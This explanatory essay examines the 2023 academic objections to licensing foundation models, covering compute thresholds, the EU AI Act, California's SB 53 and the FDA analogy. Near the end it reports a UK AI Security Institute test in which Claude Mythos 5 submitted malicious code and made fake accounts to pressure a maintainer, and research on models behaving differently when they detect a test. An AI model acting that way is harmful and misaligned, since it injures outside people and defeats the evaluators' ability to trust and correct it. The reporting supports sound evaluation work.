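# Academic objections in 2023 to licensing foundation models, and how they have held up

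## What licensing a foundation model meant in 2023 and who objected

In 2023 several AI companies, US senators and researchers proposed requiring developers to get a government licence before building or releasing the most capable AI models, much as a drug maker needs one to sell a vaccine. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made the best-known request at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman wanted a federal regulator to license every AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to revoke licences.

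Academics objected within weeks. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued in June that no government could enforce a licensing rule, and that trying to would mostly help the leading companies. In November a larger group, most of them at Stanford, added that regulators had no clear criteria for granting a licence, and that licensing models might do little about the harms people feared. Both groups thought AI needed some guardrails, but they objected to licensing.

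### The terms of the debate

A licence here means government permission that is legally required to develop or release a model. It is unrelated to copyright and to the open-source licences under which programmers share code.

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), the Stanford group's policy brief, compares licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. Disclosure requires a developer to give the public information about a system, such as what data went into it and how well it performs, while registration requires the developer to give information to the government. In an audit, someone checks whether a system complies with a rule or standard, before or after its release. None of these three, in its basic form, requires the developer to wait for approval.

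*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, the group's longer preprint (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues), compares registration to ticking a box, whereas a licence requires officials to review and deliberate before they grant it. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label. It then waits while the agency reviews them and, in some cases, inspects the manufacturer. A procedure is in practice a licence if the developer has to wait for approval, whatever the statute calls it. American law speaks of "registering" a pesticide, for example, but the environmental regulator weighs costs and benefits before it agrees. Regulators also combine the instruments, and often require registration or disclosure before they will consider a licence application.

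The proposals concerned foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an example. A frontier model is a foundation model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the main research paper on the pro-licensing side, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Since nobody can reliably predict which models those will be, they suggest that regulators start with models that advance the state of the art. They also admit that their definition is not precise enough to write into law.

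Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because training compute is a number that a developer can estimate before training starts.

The last distinction is who holds the finished model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. OpenAI shared GPT-4's weights only with its partner Microsoft and let customers use the model over the internet, which allowed it to watch for misuse. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. A regulator can make a company switch off an online service by withdrawing its licence, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Capabilities can also spread without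 the weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### What each proposal would have licensed

In 2023, people used "licensing" to mean different schemes. Some wanted to license the release of a model, while others wanted to license its development, the data centre that runs it, or the company.

Altman's version was the loosest. At the hearing, he proposed a licensing agency, safety tests that a model must pass before release (such as whether it can copy itself onto the internet), and independent audits. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) was softer, asking the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. This wording leaves open whether anyone would have to wait for permission. Senator Mazie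 Hirono said she could not imagine a scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Altman replied that the licence was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, and not for what models could do in 2023.

Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Altman's own position had changed by the time he returned to Congress two years later and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

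Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and the owner of the data centres that trained its models, endorsed Altman's call on 25 May 2023 in a policy paper called *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Under its more detailed scheme, developers of "highly capable" models would need one licence to train them and another to deploy them. The conditions would include advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments for dangerous capabilities, and testing by internal and outside experts. The data centres would also need licences, which would require them to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards. Microsoft borrowed the "know your customer" principle from banking, which requires banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. Data-centre operators might similarly report to a regulator any customer whose computing looked like a large training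 run. For applications built on the models, Microsoft thought existing law would often be enough.

Anderljung and colleagues followed in July. As Guha and colleagues summarise the scheme, a developer would need a licence to widely deploy a model that posed severe enough risks to public safety, and would get the licence by showing compliance with safety standards. Development might require a separate licence, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release, or a company might build one purely for internal use. To get the development licence, a developer might have to protect the model against theft, assess risks before the training run and keep a register of incidents. Guha and colleagues attribute the scheme to "OpenAI researchers", which is a little unfair because four of the 24 listed authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and the others came from universities, think tanks,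 a law firm and rival companies.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would have created an independent oversight body. Companies would have needed a licence from it to deploy "sophisticated general-purpose AI models" or AI for high-risk situations. Licensees would have had to test models before deployment, manage risks and data, report incidents and submit to audits. The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed in July 2023, would have licensed companies rather than individual models. A platform would have needed a licence to operate if it was "dominant", meaning that it exceeded set thresholds for monthly users and annual sales. Its top executives would have had to certify every year that it met a long list of duties on privacy, competition and the prevention of harm. A small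 laboratory would not have needed a licence, even if its model was dangerous. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

### The case for a licence

The argument for licensing is about timing. Much of the law on dangerous products takes effect after someone is harmed. If a ladder breaks, the buyer can sue, which pushes manufacturers to make better ladders. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this will work for frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and go undetected, so a developer may not know what it is about to release. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly, in ways that let people get around the developer's safeguards. If all three hold, the last chance to prevent harm may come before release, and sometimes before training, which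 is when a licence applies.

They were worried about severe harms, such as a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, or one that evades human control. They did not think the models on the market in mid-2023 could do such things, but they argued that the next generation might, and that it would be prudent to have the rules ready.

Microsoft's experience gave some support to the worry about hidden capabilities. It wrote that, despite rigorous testing before release, it had sometimes learned the outer limits of what a model could do only through controlled releases to users. It also said that society should not leave such matters to developers' "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

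Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, argued for licensing from outside the industry. He proposed a process like the FDA's, in which a developer would have to make a safety case, explain why the benefits outweigh the harms, and submit it to qualified outside reviewers. If a company is going to introduce something to a hundred million people, Marcus told the senators, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". Graham drew a comparison with nuclear power, where nobody can simply decide to build a reactor. Not all academics opposed licensing in 2023, and *Frontier AI Regulation* also had several authors with university posts.

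That paper is also more tentative than its critics sometimes suggest. It lists licensing as one option and, as another, a supervisory authority that could identify and punish developers who break safety standards, without requiring them to get permission first. It discusses licensing deployment and only "potentially" development, and it warns against overregulation.

### The objectors

Kapoor and Narayanan published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in their newsletter on 10 June 2023. They treat licensing as a form of nonproliferation, a policy usually associated with nuclear weapons that limits who may build or obtain a capability. They argue that enforcement is not feasible because malicious developers will not apply and falling costs will soon let more people train models than any government can police. They grant that licensing only the largest models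 is "perhaps" more feasible, but think it would delay proliferation by a few years at most.

The other half of the essay is about concentration. If only a handful of companies are allowed to build the best models, thousands of applications will run on the same few systems and share their security flaws. And if every employer screens CVs with the same model, a single bad score can get an applicant rejected by all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather see academics, companies and non-profit groups all building and evaluating state-of-the-art models.

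Kapoor and Narayanan argue that licensing would fail to stop models from spreading and would also concentrate them in a few companies. Both can be true if law-abiding companies obey the rule and the rest ignore it, which is presumably what they expect. Much of the argument depends on how many developers would fall into each group, which is an empirical question.

The essay appeared before *Frontier AI Regulation* and either Senate text, so it responds to the general idea of restricting who may build powerful models. Its argument about secret training runs is much weaker against a licence that covers only commercial release, because a product that millions of people use is hard to hide.

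Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, published the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* on 10 July 2023. Guha and colleagues cite it when they argue that licensing may make it harder for users to expose a model's flaws, given how much openness has helped people find and fix problems in computer security. Anderljung and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, thank both Howard and Rishi Bommasani, one of the Stanford authors, for feedback on their ideas.

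The fullest critique is the Stanford paper *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Its eleven authors include lawyers, computer scientists and political scientists. All worked at Stanford except Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who was at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who was at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The preprint and the policy brief date from November 2023. The journal version (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the *George Washington Law Review* in December 2024 and cites documents from that year, so the preprint is the better guide to what the group argued in 2023.

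Guha and colleagues assess every proposal by the same criteria. For technical feasibility, they ask whether methods exist for complying with a rule or checking compliance. For institutional feasibility, they ask whether a government has the staff, expertise and powers to administer the rule. Regulatory mismatch, which they also call vertical misalignment, occurs when a rule does little about the harm it targets even if everyone obeys it. They also look for conflicts between values, such as safety and competition. They do not consider whether Congress could pass the law.

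On technical feasibility, their main objection to licensing is that a regulator would have to set a standard without knowing what the model is for. Crash tests imitate real crashes, but a foundation model has no single use for a test to imitate, and its developer may keep changing it after approval. On institutional feasibility, they doubt that government could hire and keep the experts needed to define criteria, judge applications and catch developers who never apply.

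Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their example of mismatch. In a class exercise at MIT in 2023, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. The exercise drew wide press coverage and added to calls for regulation. Guha and colleagues then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They argue that policy should focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. If the main obstacle is access to laboratories and materials, a government could license every language model without reducing the danger. This is a fair point about the chatbots of 2023, but it cannot settle the matter for later models, because marginal risk has to be measured again as capabilities grow.

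The Stanford authors found many of the same problems with registration, disclosure and audits as with licensing. In the policy brief, they recommend that developers report harmful incidents, that government oversee independent auditors, and that existing agencies get stronger powers. They accept light registration as a complement to the incident reports and advise against a new AI super-regulator.

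Objections also came from outside the universities. At the May hearing, IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though when Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. In February 2024 Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million radio licences, criticised licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*. Wheeler called a licence "an act of exclusion" and wrote that radio licences had come to protect the businesses that held them. Yet Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea", and agreed with Altman, against the Stanford group, that there should be a new federal agency, which Wheeler wanted to enforce binding standards.

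### Four claims to keep apart

Critics often ran several objections together in 2023. They need different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

- Licensing cannot be enforced. The developers who worry a government most will not apply, and officials will not find them. This depends on how visible large training runs are, and on how quickly the cost of a given capability falls.
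- Licensing lacks criteria. Nobody can say with enough precision which models need a licence or what an applicant has to prove. The evidence here is the state of model testing, and the record of any government that has tried.
- Licensing targets the wrong harms. A scheme that everyone obeyed would still do little about the dangers that prompted it, or would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes.
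- Its advocates act in bad faith. They ask for licences in order to shut competitors out. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the lobbying "can be seen as regulatory capture", which means a regulated industry gaining control of the rules or the regulator that govern it. The Stanford brief put it more carefully: the motive "may be the risk of growing competition".

Anyone can test the claims about enforcement, criteria and harms without knowing what Altman or Microsoft privately wanted. A rule can work or fail whether a self-interested company or a sincere researcher proposed it. The prediction that licences would concentrate the market can be tested in the same way, although critics tend to make it alongside the accusation of bad faith. It is a forecast about the cost of compliance and how many firms could afford it, so it could come true whether or not the people asking for licences are honest.

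## Deciding which models need a licence

A licensing law needs a rule for deciding which models require a licence. Ideally, developers can apply it before spending money on training, and it covers the dangerous models and few others. Proposals since 2023 have relied on four kinds of test: the amount of computation used in training, what the model can do, how many people use it, and the size of its developer. Guha and colleagues also found odder suggestions, such as requiring a licence for any model that scores at least 1300 on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

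The European Union and California have since passed laws that define which models are covered. These definitions determine who must report, test and publish, but the laws don't require a licence. A licensing law would need the same kind of definition, so these laws are a fair test of the 2023 objections.

### How to estimate training compute

Most proposals start with training compute. The standard estimate is

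C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. The 6 is a count of operations. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how the parameters should change. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then N counts only the part in use.)

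Meta's Llama 3.1 family of open-weight models, released in July 2024, makes a convenient example. Meta trained both of these models on about 15 trillion tokens:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 405 billion parameters: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

*Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a running list by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the training compute of the 405-billion-parameter model at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below California's of 10^26. The 70-billion-parameter model is below both.

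The other way to estimate training compute is from the number of chips used and how long they run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 operations would take some 53,000 such chip-weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company can therefore check a customer's claim from its own records, without seeing the model or the data. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using an optimistic rental price and leaving out salaries and experiments.

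### What the Stanford authors expected to go wrong

Guha and colleagues doubted that a compute threshold would track risk. They accepted compute as a loose proxy for capability, but pointed out that better training methods let small models do what only large ones could do before. They cited Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers, including one of the paper's authors, had trained in March 2023 on the outputs of an OpenAI model. As small models improved, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring in more models. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, already had more than 120,000. Guha and colleagues thought this would be a bigger problem for licensing than for registration, because licensing is meant to cover fewer models and place heavier requirements on them.

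Cuéllar, one of the group, had been less doubtful a few months earlier. In July 2023 he co-wrote a proposal for a national registry of large AI models, with size or compute among the possible criteria.

A capability test measures something closer to what regulators care about. But according to Guha and colleagues, researchers have no agreed way to turn "could cause a catastrophe" into a measurement. A model can also fall below the standard when officials assess it and exceed it later, after someone fine-tunes it, prompts it better or connects it to other software. High scores may only mean that the test questions were in the training data, and a developer could adjust a model to score low to avoid the law.

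Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings them under the law. A capability test also cannot decide who needs a licence to start training, because the model does not exist yet. It can work shortly before release, when the US government wanted to apply the classified cyber benchmark under its June 2026 order.

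Guha and colleagues were right that a user count, like the one in the Warren–Graham bill, would have missed OpenAI before ChatGPT. A model has no users before its release, so a user count cannot trigger a check that must happen before then. User counts are better suited to harms that grow with the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The objection does not apply to the schemes proposed by Microsoft or by Anderljung and colleagues, which never depended on user numbers.

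### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave the fullest reply on compute. They began by conceding that it is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error on the training task), lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these links is imperfect.

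Defenders of a compute threshold treat it as an initial filter. Environmental regulators in the United States first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and do a full risk assessment only if it does. Officials would similarly use a compute threshold to pick out the few models that need closer examination. An initial filter needs a measure that is cheap to obtain and available early, and compute is both because developers plan expensive training runs in detail. Capability tests and risk estimates are better guides to danger, but they come later and cost more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as separate tools that cannot replace one another.

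I would not read this as a defence of licensing, and Heim and Koessler do not offer it as one.

Their principle is that cruder proxies should trigger lighter duties. They recommend using compute to decide who must notify the government, test a model and take a few precautions such as cybersecurity, and using the test results to decide on anything stricter. A licensing law could follow the same principle if crossing the compute threshold only obliged a developer to apply, and the test results determined whether it got a licence. But every applicant would still have to wait, including those with harmless models, and a duty to notify avoids that delay.

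The best-known criticism of compute thresholds came in July 2024 from Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and thought that hard-coded thresholds would probably fail. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds were for and described the existing rules inaccurately. They also expected that if compute became a worse guide to risk, it would do so gradually. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that made compute used after training much more important.

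### The thresholds in force

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the law presumes high-impact capabilities when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but a provider can contest the classification with evidence of the model's actual capabilities. This is close to the filter Heim and Koessler had in mind. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

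They must also notify the Commission within two weeks when a model crosses the threshold or is expected to. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission reasons that providers can anticipate this because large training runs need "upfront allocation of compute resources". The reply to the Stanford authors on this point is now a legal rule in the EU.

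California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All developers of such models have some duties, such as publishing a report when they release one. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, which include publishing a safety framework. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same 10^26 threshold for a reporting duty, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also included the threshold.

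By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models of at least 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it could not confidently place below that threshold, far fewer than 120,000 in total. The first model it estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These figures count each large training run once and leave out models that developers keep secret.

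Thirty models should not overwhelm a regulator. The FDA approved 221 AI medical devices in 2023 alone, according to Guha and colleagues, although a general-purpose model takes much more work to review. The later numbers are more of a problem, and the growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it. The Stanford researchers predicted that it would fall, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a given amount of compute produces more capability each year. The Commission raised a different, much lower threshold, the one for counting as a general-purpose model at all, from 10^22 in the draft to 10^23 in the final guidelines, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

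Epoch AI's list also partly supports the complaint that compute does not track risk. It includes Inflection-2, a largely forgotten chatbot model from 2023, and Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, by contrast, was better than its compute would suggest. When Epoch AI estimated that model's compute from its test scores, it got 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the true figure. The estimate is above the EU's threshold and the true figure is below it, so a capability test could easily cover the model when a compute test would not.

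Compute is hard to check from outside. In the same exercise, Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and the ones it worked out from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator would need records from the developer or its cloud provider.

### Distillation and compute after training

A training threshold does not measure how much computing a model uses to answer a question. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and it does better on many tasks when given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects a few months later. Epoch AI thinks both small models were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put them below both the EU's and California's thresholds.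 Other leading companies soon copied the method, including DeepSeek in China, which has no model on Epoch AI's list.

One fix is to count the compute that developers use to improve a model after its main training run. The EU and California both do this. Heim and Koessler advised against it because they thought that counting this compute was impractical and that the amount was too small to matter, usually about 1% of the total when they wrote. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry estimates of 10% to 20% for newer models.

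Counting later training adds little to a model's total compute. If it made up 20% of the total for a model like the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the total would rise from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the EU's threshold. Yet Heim and Koessler cite research in which improvements after training raised performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With such improvements, the same model could perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that counts all operations equally doesn't reflect how much capability these few extra operations add.

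Distillation has a similar effect. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the American law firm Fenwick, describes a developer who trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a nearly as capable "student" with less than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act's preamble says that computing used to generate synthetic training data counts towards the total, but this adds little. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 405-billion-parameter teacher that wrote a trillion tokens would add only about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's count. Fenwick notes that the student might still come under the Act, which also allows the use of benchmarks and other indicators to identify high-impact capabilities. The regulator would then be measuring capability again instead of relying on the compute threshold.

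The Act's rule for modified models leaves another gap. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, that threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts typical fine-tuning at under 1% of the original compute, so hardly anyone who fine-tunes the model will reach the threshold, whatever they teach it to do.

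Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* reasonably answers part of this objection. It argues that new dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, even if smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. A distilled model has to learn from an existing teacher model, and Epoch AI believes that the full-size o1 and o3 were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. So a regulator can still use a threshold to decide where to look for a new capability. A threshold is much worse for identifying everyone who has that capability a year later, which matters more for a licence meant to stop dangerous models from spreading than for a duty to report.

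### Covering companies instead of models

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan concluded that the law should cover large developers. Their sample wording would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They left open what those companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting supervision as strict as that of nuclear plants.

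They argue in part that "training compute" is becoming hard to define. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, should the lost work count? If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all of that use count as training? If a covered model helps to invent a more efficient design, should the next model be covered too, even though it needs much less compute? They think lawmakers could answer these questions, but that different states would answer them differently and companies would exploit the details.

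It can also be hard to decide what counts as one model. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* considered whether OpenAI's Luna and Sol were one model or two under the EU's rules on publishing summaries of training data. If Sol was built on Luna, one summary might be enough. The group decided to treat such cases as separate models in future, but that was its own judgement. A company-wide duty to keep published information up to date would largely avoid the question.

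They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a rival government steal a valuable training method, fail to screen staff who could sabotage its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are better suited to approval one at a time, because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

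The choice of rule makes a large difference to the two Llama models:

| Rule | Trigger | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training compute | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Not covered |
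| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Covered through Meta | Covered through Meta |

Spending is a better test than the number of users, because a company has to spend money before it has a product, but it could still miss a newcomer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $15 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Salaries and failed experiments would add a lot, but a company could probably build such a model without spending close to $1 billion a year. SB 53's revenue test has a similar weakness, since a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would escape the heavier duties. An advantage of combining the two tests is that the laboratory would still have the basic duties if its model exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a combination could be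 a sensible intermediate step.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their own proposal. The first is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. The second is that if models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss many of those models' developers. They admit they have no very good answer to this. Governments might turn to strict controls on possessing and using such models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work for long without close international cooperation.

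## Deciding what a model must prove, and who can judge it

Once a law defines which models need one, an official must decide whether to grant a licence. The official needs a standard for judging the developer's test results and a rule for what happens when the developer changes the model. In the policy brief, Guha and colleagues wrote that it would take "months, if not years" to establish a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing before release.

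Three years later, companies and governments test models much more, and the tests catch some models that should not go on sale. But there is still no agreed way to show that a model is safe enough.

### Testing a product with no fixed use

Guha and colleagues at Stanford note that testers can crash cars in realistic ways, whereas foundation models have no single use for a test to imitate. Even a crash test can miss something important. They cite a *Consumer Reports* article suggesting that women may fare worse than men in real crashes because testers have mostly used dummies with male anatomy.

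Researchers call foundation models "taskless" because developers train them to learn general patterns in text or images and leave customers to find uses for them. One customer might use a model to summarise contracts and another to answer patients' questions, and a good score on one task is weak evidence of how well the model will do the other. In 2023 researchers were still finding out where the models worked and where they failed.

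The lack of a fixed task is a good argument against a licence that certifies a model as safe for general use. It is a weaker argument against the scheme that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, which focused on a few severe dangers, because the regulator can choose a task to test for each one. Whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network is a definite question, however many harmless uses the model has. The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, also focuses on specific dangers. Developers of the most powerful models who follow it must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

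Once the task is chosen, someone must still decide how much capability is too much and how to measure it. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical methods available at the time. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Position* found that researchers did not know how to do such evaluations comprehensively and reliably. Many risks had no evaluation, and it was often unclear whether the existing evaluations measured the right thing.

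This had not changed much by September 2026 for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there were still no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could prove wrong. Cotra wants outside evaluators to have a role, but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

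### What drug regulators can measure

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the comparison with drugs in detail. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, had already written a history of how the FDA regulates medicines.

They use the term "approval regulation" for a scheme in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. Most of the cost comes from the testing rather than the regulator's decision. The company tests in the way the regulator wants because it needs the approval, and it has a reason to behave well because it will need approval for later products. These incentives should also work on AI developers, since they release new models so often.

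The FDA can run such a scheme because of conditions that took decades to develop. Carpenter and Ezell compare them with conditions in frontier AI:

| What approval relies on | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A single molecule | A model that its developer and customers keep modifying |
| Known companies | Firms with staff who deal with regulators full-time | A few well-known developers, and many other companies that adapt their models |
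| Measurable risks | Familiar injuries, with rates estimated from large trials | Harms that may have no precedent |
| Visible testing | Companies must register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people | Companies test largely in private and document the results unevenly |
| Visible development | Insurers and doctors make an unapproved drug hard to sell | Large training runs may show up in computing records, but small modifications may not |

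The industry's structure is the feature best suited to licensing. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a few large companies may continue to dominate, and a regulator can get to know a few companies. By 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had created jobs or teams for documenting how they assess catastrophic risks. Carpenter and Ezell judge that measurement is probably the feature least suited to licensing.

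Doctors know that many drugs strain the liver, and they know how to measure the harm. This gives drug regulators a known harm to test for, which AI regulators lack. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). A developer can easily get a sample that large by running an AI model 3,000 times, or three million. But the calculation assumes that the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later, and nobody can be sure that test prompts resemble the ones a model will receive in use.

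A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, which a liver in a drug trial cannot do. Carpenter and Ezell cite research suggesting that training might teach advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

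Some possible harms have no past cases from which to estimate their probability. Carpenter and Ezell borrow the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. With AI, there may also be outcomes that nobody has thought of. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, tend to look for problems they have already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

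Carpenter and Ezell think that the conditions for approval may not exist yet, but that better tests and a more settled industry could create them.

### Approving a model that keeps changing

A developer will keep updating a licensed model to correct errors and adapt it to new conditions. Google, for example, changed its AI systems in May 2024 after they produced false information. An update can also alter a model's behaviour in unwelcome ways or make it easier to misuse, so Guha and colleagues ask how big a change must be before the developer has to apply again. Users would have to wait for fixes if every update needed approval, but if no update did, the licence would soon cover a version that nobody uses any more.

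The FDA already faces this question with medical devices that contain AI. It had approved 950 of them by August 2024. The first approval was in 1995, but 760 came from 2018 to 2023. Guha and colleagues regard the FDA's approval process as an existing licensing scheme for AI and an early sign of how any other would fare.

The FDA handles updates through a "predetermined change control plan". In its original application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan can cover limited updates over time, but not a move to a new setting or a new group of patients. This is a trade-off, because AI that works well in one hospital may do worse in another, or in the same hospital a few years later, and may need adapting.

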